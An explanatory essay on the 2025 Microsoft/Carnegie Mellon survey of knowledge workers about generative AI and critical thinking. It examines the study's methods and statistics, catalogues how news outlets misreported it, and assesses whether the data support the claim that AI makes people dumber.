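# Media Coverage of the Microsoft Critical Thinking Study and the Claim That AI Makes Us Dumber

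## What the Microsoft survey measured and found

In the Microsoft survey, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) questioned 319 knowledge workers about how they think when they use generative AI at work. Knowledge workers are people who mainly handle information in their jobs, such as programmers, teachers and administrators. Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, produce text, images or code from a written request. Hao-Ping Lee worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the six co-authors worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. They presented the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, in Yokohama in spring 2025 at CHI, a large annual conference on how people use computers.

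Journalists wrote about the paper before the conference began. An early 404 Media article, *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*, took its headline from a phrase in the paper's introduction, where the authors restate an older argument about automation. BroBible ran a blunter headline, *New Microsoft Study Claims Using AI Makes People Dumber*. Through headlines like these, many readers came to know the survey as evidence that AI harms the mind, but its data are workers' own accounts of particular tasks.

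### Who took part and what they did

Lee and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people answer research questionnaires for pay. They accepted only people who reported using generative AI at work at least once a week. They discarded 14 of the 333 responses because the written answers showed too little effort. The remaining 319 participants spent an average of 43 minutes on the questionnaire and received £10 each. Of these participants, 72% were under 35 and 97% used ChatGPT. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common, at 18%. The United Kingdom had more participants than any other country, but only 12% of the total.

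Each participant described three occasions when they had used an AI tool for work. The researchers asked for one example of creating something, one of finding or working with information and one of getting advice, though participants with no experience of one type could substitute another. This produced 957 examples, of which the researchers kept 936 after removing those that were too vague, duplicated or not about generative AI. One teacher had made a picture for a lesson on hand washing, a pharmacist had written up professional development records, and a trader had asked ChatGPT for ways to improve.

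The Microsoft survey did not test participants' thinking, and it had no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, point out that research of this kind records how users perceive their own thinking, which may differ from how they perform. In their own experiment, they measured performance by having participants read a set of documents of uneven quality, some of them in conflict, and write an essay defending a decision, which the researchers could score.

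### What counted as critical thinking

For a definition the researchers went to Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his co-authors published in 1956 to classify what students learn to do. It has six activities:

- knowledge: recalling facts, terms and answers
- comprehension: organising, summarising or translating ideas
- application: using what one knows to solve a new problem
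- analysis: breaking something into parts and working out how they relate
- synthesis: putting parts together into a new whole
- evaluation: judging information or work against criteria

This definition is broad enough to include remembering a fact, which many people would hesitate to call "critical thinking". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that scholars dispute the scheme. They chose it partly because educators have long used it and partly because its six items fit easily into a questionnaire.

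The researchers also asked about the "enaction" of critical thinking, meaning actions that signal it, such as checking a source or rewriting a request to the tool, because they reasoned that people find it hard to observe and report pure thought. They did not want to judge thinking from the finished work alone either. Earlier research had found that people using the same AI tools tend to produce more similar results than people working without them. This tendency, called mechanised convergence, could be read as a sign of weaker critical thinking. The researchers call it a flawed proxy, since a worker who pastes in the AI's text unchanged may have thought hard before deciding to keep it.

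Before answering, participants saw examples of critical thinking with AI, such as checking the tone of a generated email or the accuracy of code. The examples were meant to help them recognise such behaviour in their own work, but may also have made it easier to answer yes.

The survey had two main outcomes, and much depends on keeping them apart.

The survey measured perceived enaction with a yes-or-no question. For each example, participants said whether they had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" while doing that task with the tool. Even a single check of the output would justify a yes, and the answer doesn't show how well the person thought. The survey also had no question about whether they would have thought critically on the same task without AI.

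Perceived effort does involve a comparison, but participants had to make it from memory or imagination. For each of Bloom's six activities, they rated whether it had taken much less, less, about the same, more or much more effort than without AI. They could also mark an activity as irrelevant to the task. The item begins "Did GenAI make your work easier or harder?" and does not include the words "critical thinking", a label the researchers applied through their definition.

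### When workers reported thinking critically

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. To see what distinguished these from the rest, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that here estimated how the chance that a participant reported critical thinking varied with each factor while the others stayed fixed. The model accounted for each person having supplied several examples.

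Participants rated three of the factors from 1 to 5 for each task: their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, their self-confidence (how sure they were that they could do it without AI), and their confidence in evaluating the AI's output. Two more factors were the participant's general tendency to reflect on their work and overall trust in generative AI. The model also included the type of task and the participant's gender, age, and whether their occupation was at high risk of automation.

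Confidence in AI had a coefficient of −0.69 per point. Coefficients in this kind of model act on the odds, which are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Raising the constant e to the power −0.69 gives about 0.5, so each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halves the odds of a yes.

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on some task. The odds are 0.60 divided by 0.40, or 1.5. For an otherwise identical task where the worker rates the AI one point higher, the odds are about 0.75, which is a chance of 0.75 divided by 1.75, or about 43%. With a second point, the chance would be about 27%. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other factors, always starting from 60%.

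| Factor | Coefficient | A 60% chance becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI, one point higher | −0.69 | 43% |
| Self-confidence, one point higher | 0.26 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating output, one point higher | 0.31 | 67% |
| Tendency to reflect, one standard deviation higher | 0.52 | 72% |
| General trust in AI, one standard deviation higher | −0.01 | 60% (no significant link) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, so the last two rows are not on the same scale as the first three. The evidence is strongest for confidence in AI and for the tendency to reflect. It is weaker for self-confidence and for confidence in evaluating output. Both links passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the second only barely. Task type, gender, age and occupation showed no significant link.

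Participants' confidence in AI for a given task mattered a lot, but their general trust in AI did not matter. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because people's reliance on AI varies from task to task, so the task ratings had already captured whatever a general attitude could explain. A person might trust ChatGPT to write a polite email but not to provide a legal citation.

The paper's abstract reports that higher confidence in AI is associated with "less critical thinking". The survey recorded critical thinking as a yes or no for each example, so "less" means that a yes was less likely. The analysis compares examples as people described them at one point in time, and the authors state that it does not establish causation.

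The questionnaire had no question about how often people used AI, so frequency of use was not among the predictors. The researchers knew only that every participant used AI at least once a week. The survey therefore does not compare heavy users with light users, or users with non-users.

### How much effort they reported

Most answers about effort said that the activity took less effort with AI. The shares below exclude examples where the participant marked the activity as irrelevant, so each row is based on 753 to 849 examples.

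| Activity | Less or much less effort with AI | About the same | More or much more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Comprehension | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Application | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Analysis | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Synthesis | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Evaluation was easier with AI in most cases, but participants reported extra effort for it about three times as often as for any other activity. That makes sense if they used the tool to write drafts and then had to judge those drafts themselves.

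Participants often reported both critical thinking and reduced effort in the same example. Of the 936 examples, participants reported critical thinking in 555 and easier comprehension in 668, so at least 287 must have involved both. A report of reduced effort therefore doesn't mean that the person stopped thinking.

Lee and colleagues list four possible explanations for a worker's report that critical thinking took less effort. The worker may have done as much critical thinking as before but felt supported in it, handed some of it to the tool, or done less of it overall. They may also have been thinking of the whole job as easier.

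Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using something outside the head, such as a list, a phone or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes a task's information-processing requirements to reduce mental demand. Their examples include tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The term does not imply harm. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a recent paper on reminders, offloading can reduce people's memory errors in experiments by a factor of ten or more. Lee and colleagues apply the idea to workers who rely on AI for tasks they feel less able to do themselves.

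The researchers also ran a regression for each of the six effort ratings, scoring "much less" as −2 and "much more" as +2. Higher confidence in AI was associated with lower effort for every activity except application, where the link was not significant. The effects were modest, and the largest was for evaluation, where each additional point of confidence in AI went with a rating 0.23 lower. At that rate, the difference between "not at all confident" and "extremely confident" is a little under one step on the effort scale. Higher self-confidence went with slightly more effort in application and evaluation.

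The two general traits predicted different outcomes, which is another reason to treat the outcomes separately. Tendency to reflect was one of the stronger predictors of a yes answer on critical thinking, but it had no significant link with effort on any activity. General trust in AI did not predict the yes-or-no answer, but it was associated with lower effort on four of the six activities.

### Where the effort went

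Participants also explained their answers in their own words, and the researchers sorted these explanations into themes. The explanations described a shift in effort more than a reduction. Workers spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. When solving problems, they shifted their effort towards fitting the AI's answer into the job. Instead of carrying out tasks themselves, they put effort into directing and overseeing the tool, a role the researchers call "stewardship".

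A nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. A lawyer looking for relevant laws found that ChatGPT tended to make things up to suit his argument, and that checking by hand took valuable time. A programmer said that making the generated code fit the existing code "was more effort than just doing it myself in the end".

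Microsoft Research's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025), the company's own summary for the conference, states that participants reported putting more effort into critical thinking with AI than without it on high-stakes tasks that required accuracy, and less on routine, low-stakes tasks under time pressure. The written answers include examples of both. But the questionnaire did not ask participants to rate the stakes, and the regressions did not include them, so this contrast has weaker support than the findings on confidence.

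The most common reason participants gave for not thinking critically was that they trusted and relied on the tool, which 83 of the 319 mentioned. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do that, and "just never thought about it". Fifty-five described the task as trivial, such as writing a social media post or summarizing meeting minutes. Forty-four cited a lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and who used AI to save time.

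Some participants wanted to do better but could not. Fifty-eight described difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, often because they did not know the subject well enough to judge them, and 72 had trouble getting the tool to improve its output. For 11 participants, critical thinking was not part of their job. One of them used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns, which colleagues then verified and rewrote.

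## How news outlets reported the survey

Microsoft put the paper on its website in January 2025. News coverage began on 10 February with an article in 404 Media, an American technology news site. Two business magazines covered it the next day, Fortune in Berger's *AI might already be warping our brains* (2025) and Entrepreneur in Shibu's *Using ChatGPT?* (2025). By the end of that week the coverage included Gizmodo's *Microsoft Study Finds Relying on AI Kills Your Critical Thinking Skills* and a column in The Telegraph by the economist Noreena Hertz (2025), *AI risks making us all stupid*.

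Some of these articles drew on earlier ones. Futurism and Windows Central's *Will an overreliance on Copilot and ChatGPT make you dumb?* both credited 404 Media. TweakTown's *Microsoft's latest study confirms it* lists Gizmodo and Microsoft as its sources, and its writer must have consulted the paper too, because the article quotes a passage that Gizmodo's does not. The discussion site Slashdot reprinted several of Gizmodo's paragraphs on 14 February as *Microsoft Study Finds Relying on AI Kills Your Critical Thinking Skills* (2025). One reader complained in the comments that the site had run the story four days earlier.

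The story returned in April, when Live Science published *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns* with an illustration of a brain "atrophying in cyberspace". BroBible cited Live Science, so its "Makes People Dumber" headline came later.

Headlines often went further than the articles under them. Tech.co's *AI Deteriorates Your Brain, According to Microsoft Study* opens by saying that AI "could have a negative impact" on critical thinking. TweakTown wrote "AI is making us dumber" in its headline, but only that AI "may contribute to a decline" in its first sentence. Even 404 Media asked later in its article whether all this meant that AI is making us dumb, and answered that the researchers' perspective "is not that simple". These examples can't show how common each mistake was across the coverage.

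### Background reported as findings

The phrase "atrophied and unprepared" comes from the second paragraph of the paper, before Lee and colleagues describe their survey. The sentence begins "As Bainbridge noted, a key irony of automation is". 404 Media started its quotation at "[A] key irony" and followed it with "the researchers wrote", which removed the only sign that the idea was Bainbridge's. Other outlets started the quotation at the same point and also credited the researchers.

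*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, covers industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. She argued that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking control when it fails.

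Taking control requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, and the output changes smoothly. An inexperienced operator makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to be needed when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

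Bainbridge made a similar case about knowledge. People more easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. There was also a short-term problem. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to step in during an emergency can't prepare this way.

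Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift or practice on a simulator. She suggested, as a "final irony", that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

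The words "atrophied" and "musculature" come from Lee and colleagues' paraphrase of Lisanne Bainbridge, not from her paper. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies to argue that people lose particular skills, such as steadying a chemical process, when they no longer practise them. Her argument gives a reason to suspect that workers who hand a task to AI will get worse at that task. The Microsoft survey could not test this, because the researchers questioned each person only once and did not measure anyone's skill.

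Several outlets reported mechanised convergence as a finding of the survey. Lee and colleagues were describing earlier research when they wrote of "a less diverse set of outcomes for the same task". Their survey could not have produced this result, because its participants each described different tasks and there was no group working without AI. 404 Media introduced the sentence with "The researchers also found that", and Gizmodo called it "another noteworthy finding". Futurism went further and reported that AI use "appeared to hinder creativity".

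404 Media also quoted the next sentence of the paper, in which the authors acknowledge that one could interpret such convergence as a deterioration of critical thinking. The quotation ends just before the word "However", after which the authors say that this interpretation lacks direct evidence and rests on a flawed proxy.

TweakTown made a similar cut in a passage on memory. In their review of earlier research, Lee and colleagues mention some people's fear that handing over work such as literature reviews will harm our ability to learn and remember, a supposed effect known as "digital amnesia". They add in the same sentence that the evidence for it is "largely inconclusive". TweakTown left out that remark and listed digital amnesia among the outcomes of over-reliance on AI.

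In a subtler case, Berger wrote in Fortune that researchers "find" that, without routine practice, "cognitive abilities can deteriorate over time". The paper bases that claim on a 1998 review of research on skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Berger was more careful than most about the atrophy remark, though, and told readers that the researchers were "citing past findings".

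The table shows how nine outlets handled three passages from the paper's introduction.

| Outlet | Whom it credited for "atrophied and unprepared" | "Used improperly" | "Less diverse" outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | The researchers | Cut from the quotation | Reported as a finding |
| Fortune (Berger) | Past findings | Kept | Reported as a finding |
| Entrepreneur (Shibu) | The researchers | Kept | Not mentioned |
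| Gizmodo | Did not quote it | Did not quote it | Reported as a finding |
| Futurism | The researchers | Kept | Reported as a finding |
| Windows Central | The researchers | Left out | Not mentioned |
| TweakTown | Did not quote it | Did not quote it | Reported as a finding |
| Live Science | The researchers | Kept | Not mentioned |
| BroBible | The researchers | Kept | Not mentioned |

### A missing condition and a different variable

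Another sentence in the paper's introduction reads, "Used improperly, technologies can and do result in the deterioration of cognitive faculties". It comes just after a list of technologies that people once feared, including writing, printing and calculators. 404 Media left out "Used improperly" and attached the second half of the sentence to its own statement that people who increasingly rely on generative AI use less critical thinking. This turned a general remark about the misuse of technology into a claim about the consequences of using AI. Futurism took the story from 404 Media but kept "Used improperly" in the quotation.

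PC Gamer's headline altered a different sentence. In their conclusion, Lee and colleagues write that generative AI "can potentially lead to" overreliance and diminished skill for solving problems independently. According to the headline on Bentley's article, a "Microsoft co-authored paper suggests the regular use of gen-AI can leave users" with that diminished skill. The headline drops "potentially" and adds "regular use", although the survey included only regular users and had no comparison group.

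The survey's result concerned people's confidence in AI for a particular task, but many reports presented it as a result about how much they used AI. 404 Media's subheading was "the more people use AI at their job, the less critical thinking they use", and Futurism's opening made the same claim. Gizmodo's subheading attributed to researchers a warning that "the more you use AI, the more your cognitive abilities deteriorate".

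People who use AI more often aren't necessarily more confident in it. The lawyer in the survey who caught ChatGPT making things up might use it every day and still check each answer, while someone who uses it once a week for a job they are sure it can do might check nothing. If frequent use were the problem, the remedy would be to use AI less, but the survey results suggest that people should instead get better at judging when to trust it. Gizmodo also presented a difference between tasks as a decline over time. Shibu and Tech.co both correctly described the result in terms of confidence.

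### Reversed and invented results

Gizmodo reported one finding backwards, writing that participants described a "perceived enaction of critical thinking" when they felt they could rely on the AI tool. The survey used that term for participants saying they had thought critically, which became less likely as their confidence in the AI rose. 404 Media had made the same mistake, reporting that the more confidence workers had in the AI, the more they observed this enaction. The error may have come from misreading "enaction" as something like "inaction", since both sentences would then make sense. Both articles go on to report correctly that workers with less confidence in AI did more critical thinking, so a reader would probably still understand the finding. Slashdot reprinted Gizmodo's reversed sentence without comment.

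Windows Central reported that employees who used AI confidently "encountered issues" in scenarios that tested their critical thinking. The survey included no such scenarios; participants described work they had already done, and nobody scored it. The site's headline states what the Microsoft study says, then adds a quotation after a colon, "I already feel like I have lost some brain cells", which therefore reads like a participant's words. The remark did not come from a participant, but it echoes social media comments cited later in the article.

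TweakTown reported that respondents often mistook "copy-pasting with minor tweaks" for critical thinking. The quotation marks suggest that the phrase is the researchers', but it does not appear in the paper's main text, questionnaire or list of themes. Lee and colleagues describe a different mistake, in which participants sometimes conflated less effort in using AI with less effort in thinking critically.

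BroBible concluded that AI can damage people "emotionally", based on the finding that higher self-confidence goes with more critical thinking. The self-confidence ratings measured only how confident people were that they could do one task without AI. The researchers did not ask about emotional harm, and a drop in these ratings would not count as such harm.

Parmy Olson, a more influential writer, changed the finding less obviously in a column for Bloomberg Opinion that newspapers in several countries could reprint. The Taipei Times (2025) carried it on 19 February, and India's Deccan Herald ran it as *Why did Microsoft admit that AI is making us dumb*. Olson wrote that workers practised their skills less on tasks where they trusted AI and, as a result, "self-reported an atrophying of skills", but the questionnaire had no item on whether anyone's skills had changed.

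Olson added that several respondents "started to doubt their abilities" at tasks like checking grammar or composing legal letters, and that this led them to accept whatever the AI gave them. Lee and colleagues do report such doubts, citing one participant for each of those two tasks. But "started" suggests that AI use caused the doubts, which Lee and colleagues do not report. They describe people who already felt unsure of themselves and accepted the AI's output by default.

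Olson also looked for Microsoft's motive in the paper, and found a clue in the researchers' worry about creating products "that do not address workers' real needs". She wrote "products", but the paper's word is "interventions", meaning measures to support critical thinking. The line is therefore weaker evidence of commercial strategy than she suggested.

A blog post from April 2025 with the same title as the paper claims the paper showed that generative AI improves short-term efficiency by 31–44% and could reduce independent problem-solving capacity by 19–28% over six months. Neither figure appears in the paper, and its survey could not have measured a change over six months because each participant answered it only once.

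### A decrease without a starting point

Live Science reported "a stark decrease in the self-reported scrutiny" that workers applied to AI output, citing a figure of 40% of tasks done without any critical thinking. The figure is correct, since participants reported no critical thinking in 381 of the 936 examples. But the survey could not show a decrease, because it did not measure how often workers thought critically before they used AI or how often they would have without it. People write plenty of routine emails and meeting notes without much reflection. Without AI, workers might have reported no critical thinking for 40% of the same tasks, which would mean no decrease, or for 10%, which would mean a large one.

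Participants did make a comparison when they answered the questions about effort, but effort is different from scrutiny. They most often reported extra effort for evaluation, the activity closest to scrutiny.

Live Science also wrote that the paper had "not yet been peer-reviewed", though it mentioned that the researchers would present their findings at CHI later that month. CHI's reviewers assess full papers before the conference accepts them, and Lee and colleagues thank their reviewers in the acknowledgments.

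### Accurate reports and the paper's own wording

Many of the outlets that got details wrong still told readers how the researchers collected the data. 404 Media, Gizmodo, TweakTown and Live Science all mentioned self-reports, and Berger wrote of "perceived" critical thinking.

The trade and education press was generally more restrained. The headline of Campus Technology's *Study* warns only that generative AI "could inhibit" critical thinking, as does that of *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) in its sister publication, THE Journal. Both articles open by linking critical thinking to workers' confidence in the AI or in themselves. Campus Technology is less careful later, when it attributes to the researchers the view that AI "is eroding critical thinking" and cites as evidence three changes that the paper describes as shifts in effort.

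The Decoder's *GenAI turns knowledge workers from problem solvers to AI output verifiers* put those shifts in its headline. It also noted that respondents reported more effort in about 16% of the answers on evaluation, and that the researchers cite the "irony of automation" and had not established causation. TechRadar's *Shut it all down?* warned that the survey recorded only perceptions, but it also claimed that people felt their thinking was less sharp than before they used AI.

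Some of the stronger language came from the researchers themselves. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation, but their introduction lists among the findings that AI tools encourage over-reliance, with "confidence in the tool often diminishing independent problem-solving". A journalist who repeated that line accurately would still have reported a causal claim. Microsoft Research also used the muscle metaphor in a later blog post about this survey and related work, warning that people may get the job done faster "at the risk of weakening our cognitive 'muscles'".

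## Whether the survey supports the claim that AI makes us dumber

Getting from the Microsoft survey to the headline claim takes three premises:

1. Workers think less critically when they use AI.
2. AI is the cause.
3. Thinking less on such tasks weakens the ability to think.

If all three premises are true, AI makes people less able, at least when they use it this way often enough. The survey offers some evidence for the first, weak evidence for the second and none for the third.

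"Dumber" suggests a loss of ability, whereas the survey's ratings were about effort. Putting less effort into a task is different from thinking worse while doing it, and both are different from losing an ability. Someone who uses a phone to split a restaurant bill makes less effort, probably gets a better answer and can still divide. A tired programmer who accepts faulty code has thought badly that afternoon, but may be just as able the next morning.

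### Less effort or worse thinking

Lee and colleagues give four explanations for why workers might report less effort, and each affects the first premise differently. The premise is true if workers thought less, and false if they thought as hard as before with the tool's support. If workers were really describing the effort of the whole job, their ratings don't support the premise. Offloading is harder to classify, because the worker does less of the thinking but the finished work may be just as well thought out.

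Some of the written answers fit the first explanation. Two participants described less effort but did not describe worse thinking. One used ChatGPT to write a complicated message to a colleague she did not know, and said that the tool "broke down the problem", which helped her consider what someone without her background knowledge would understand. The other used to send his texts through several rounds of checks by other people. With AI, he could ask for alternative versions and decide for himself what he liked.

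The ratings alone can't show which explanation applies to a given task. Lee and colleagues observed that participants occasionally confused the effort of using AI with the effort of thinking critically, often when they were satisfied with its answers. The researchers suspect that people rarely think about critical thinking in their daily work and so may report it inaccurately. But they see a hint that people evaluate the output less when it looks right, which would support the premise. They suggest that future studies ask people to think aloud while working, or test them on tasks.

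Critics objected to both the self-reports and the definition of critical thinking. Brown and Ellerton, who teach philosophy at the University of Queensland, argue in *Is AI making us stupider?* that the study relied too much on participants' own accounts, which are open to bias. Underwood, a retired education professor who specialises in assessment, writes in *Lazy Brain Syndrome* that he had expected "evidence from brain imaging at a minimum". Brain imaging would not have helped much, though, since it shows brain activity and not how well someone reasons. Scoring people's work on a set task would come closer to measuring that.

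The critics also consider Bloom's taxonomy out of date. It ranks six activities from recall at the bottom to evaluation at the top, but Brown and Ellerton point out that evaluation can come at the start of an inquiry or be very easy. This objection weakens the survey only to a limited extent, because the researchers analysed each activity separately and did not combine the six into a score. Underwood goes too far when he claims that the researchers chose the taxonomy because it fails to capture the complexity of higher-order thinking. Its simplicity was only one of their reasons, and another was that it had long survived criticism.

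A better objection, from Brown and Ellerton, is that the taxonomy lists things a critical thinker does without requiring the person to do them well. They think a critical thinker also cares about the truth. Participants mostly described checking whether the output served its purpose, such as whether it followed their request or worked as intended. An advertisement can meet all the client's requirements and still mislead its readers. Brown and Ellerton therefore ask whether the study measured critical thinking at all.

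If the survey did not measure critical thinking, it can't show that critical thinking has declined or that it is safe. Brown and Ellerton don't fully follow this reasoning when they conclude from the survey's confidence results that AI "does not harm one's critical thinking" if one has it to begin with. Those results don't support that conclusion either.

Workers' reports are still evidence. In Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?*, Briana Vecchione, who studies chatbot users at the nonprofit Data & Society, called the research preliminary but said the findings matched what she and others had been seeing. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a prominent critic of the AI industry, also thought such work was worth taking seriously.

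Workers know things about their own work that the finished product doesn't show, such as whether they read an email before sending it. They are also probably more likely to overstate how carefully they check than to invent a lapse, so the 381 examples in which they reported no critical thinking deserve some weight. Their comparisons with working without AI are weaker evidence, because they had to estimate what the same task would otherwise have involved.

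In *Does AI Kill Critical Thinking?*, Law, who directs first-year writing at Kennesaw State University in Georgia, accepts that AI changes where people put their effort but denies that this means they think less. She collected feedback from 112 adult learners who used her method of prompting AI in online writing courses, and 89% agreed that it helped them think critically about their writing. This shows that some users feel AI makes them think more, but it relies on self-report, as does the evidence she is answering. The respondents were also taking a course in a method that Law promotes.

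### Easy tasks as a rival explanation

The second premise is that AI causes the reduction, but the paper states, "Our analysis does not establish causation." The survey's clearest result was that workers with more confidence in the AI for a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, but this could happen even if confidence had no influence on thinking.

The participant who "just never thought about it" when asking ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional had called this "a simple task". When a task is easy, people have good reason to trust the tool and little reason to check its work. Confidence and a lack of checking would then go together because the task's ease causes both.

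To see how large this effect could be, suppose workers describe 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. They think critically about 30% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, regardless of their confidence in the AI. But they have high confidence in it for 80 of the easy tasks and only 20 of the hard ones.

| | Critical thinking on easy tasks | Critical thinking on hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
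| High confidence in AI | 24 of 80 (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Low confidence in AI | 6 of 20 (30%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Confidence makes no difference within each kind of task. But the last column shows critical thinking in 70% of the low-confidence cases and 40% of the high-confidence ones, so someone who saw only that column might conclude that trusting AI stops people from thinking.

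A regression can correct for difficulty only if it includes a measure of difficulty. Lee and colleagues did not have one, and they list task difficulty and skill among the things future studies could measure. They did include task type, but their three categories were so broad that a birthday message and a legal contract would both count as "creation".

There is some evidence that task ease is not the whole explanation. People presumably feel more confident in their own ability on easy tasks, so if ease explained everything, self-confidence should also have been associated with less critical thinking, but in the survey it was associated with more. However, self-confidence also reflects skill, and skilled workers may be better at spotting what needs checking. Task ease remains a plausible explanation, but these data cannot confirm it or rule it out.

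Low confidence in AI could also result from checking its answers, because a worker who checks will sometimes catch mistakes. The lawyer who found ChatGPT inventing things to suit his argument may have had low confidence in it because he had checked.

Even if confidence reduces checking, the survey cannot show that using AI does, because everyone surveyed used AI. To test whether using AI reduces checking, researchers would need to give people the same tasks and randomly decide who gets the tool.

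### From one task to a lasting loss

The survey did not measure anyone's skill, so it could not test the third premise, but Lee and colleagues do argue for it. They accept that critical thinking may be unnecessary on low-stakes tasks such as checking grammar. But they warn that people who save it for high-stakes tasks will get too little practice, and their ability may have weakened by the time they need it. They base this warning on Bainbridge and on the 1998 review of skill decay by Winfred Arthur and colleagues.

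It's reasonable to expect people to get worse at things they stop doing, but it's less clear how far the loss spreads. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates skills from basic cognitive abilities. A skill is a learned way of doing a particular kind of task, such as arithmetic or flying a plane. Basic cognitive abilities, such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), are general capacities that people use in many tasks.

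These psychologists expect that people who leave a skill entirely to AI will struggle to learn it, or lose some of it if they already have it. They are less worried about basic abilities, which seem hard to raise or lower. Research on cognitive training has generally found that people get better at the tasks they practise but not much better at others, so a lack of practice may not weaken basic abilities much either.

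Cash and colleagues treat this as an open question. Schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, so years of relying on AI might change them too, especially in early childhood. But current evidence supports the third premise much more strongly for particular skills that people hand over completely than for general intelligence, which is what "dumber" suggests to most readers.

The training research also raises a doubt about the Microsoft paper's argument. If practice on one task does little for another, skipping the checks on routine emails may do little harm to a lawyer's ability to check a contract. The argument depends on the two tasks drawing on the same skill. Sometimes they will, as when both involve proofreading, but the paper gives no evidence of how often. Cognitive training is also very different from office work, so this research doesn't refute the argument,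 though it is a reason for caution.

Workers who use AI may spend less time drafting and more time judging drafts, so their drafting might suffer while their judgement improves. Thirteen of the 319 participants said they thought critically to develop their skills. One studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email and reported that his later emails "required less correction". A programmer made sure he understood each solution well enough to manage by himself the next time. Thirteen is a small number, and these are self-reports too, but they describe skills improving rather than decaying.

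### What the authors have said

In their public statements, the researchers do not dispute the headlines. Lev Tankelevitch, a senior researcher at Microsoft and the study's third author, answered most of the reporters. He told Berger at Fortune by email that AI "works best as a thought partner" and that some evidence shows it improving critical thinking when educators guide its use. But he added that people who view a task as low-stakes "may not review outputs as critically".

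Tankelevitch gave Undark and New Scientist almost the same sentence about low-stakes tasks. In the New Scientist interview, which The Star's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to critical thinking?* (2025) quotes, he added that people naturally evaluate more critically when the stakes are higher. His account is much more careful than "AI makes us dumber", but it is an odd summary of the survey because it draws only on the written answers and leaves out the result about confidence in AI.

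The sentence also appears in Fast Company Middle East's *Science shows AI is probably making you dumber. Luckily, there's a fix*, where Tankelevitch said more. He argued that offloading is not bad in itself, since it can free people for harder thinking. He also noted that users who suspect a mistake "don't always have the expertise to correct it", a problem that better habits alone would not solve. As evidence of benefits, he mentioned an early study in Nigeria suggesting that AI tutors, with teachers guiding the work, could help students make two years of progress in six weeks.

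It would be unfair to read these answers as agreement with the headlines, because reporters usually collect statements before anyone writes the headline, and Tankelevitch may not have known what his would be. Researchers can still object afterwards, as Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT did when a study she led on brain activity during essay writing attracted similar coverage later in 2025. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, she explained that her team had not found that AI made participants "stupid" or "dumb". Hao-Ping Lee and Sean Rintel, two of Tankelevitch's co-authors, do not appear to have commented publicly on the headlines about their own paper.

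Advait Sarkar, the second author, came closer to endorsing them. In September 2025 he gave a talk at TEDAI Vienna called *How to stop AI from killing your critical thinking*. The annotated transcript, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025), correctly describes the survey as finding that workers "reported" putting less effort into critical thinking with AI than without it. A few sentences later, Sarkar omits "reported" when he sums up the effects of AI on ideas as "we think about them less critically". Soon afterwards he jokes that when we don't use our brains, "they get worse at brain things". His notes to this passage cite Bainbridge and research on smartphones and memory, but not the survey.

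The company's blog posts vary in the same way. The Microsoft Research post that previewed the conference, with Rintel as first author, mostly sticks to what participants "report" and "say". In *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that research on AI and thinking has had mixed results. But they also write that AI "can lead" workers to put less effort into critical thinking, and warn that people who let AI think for them risk "hollowing out" their skills.

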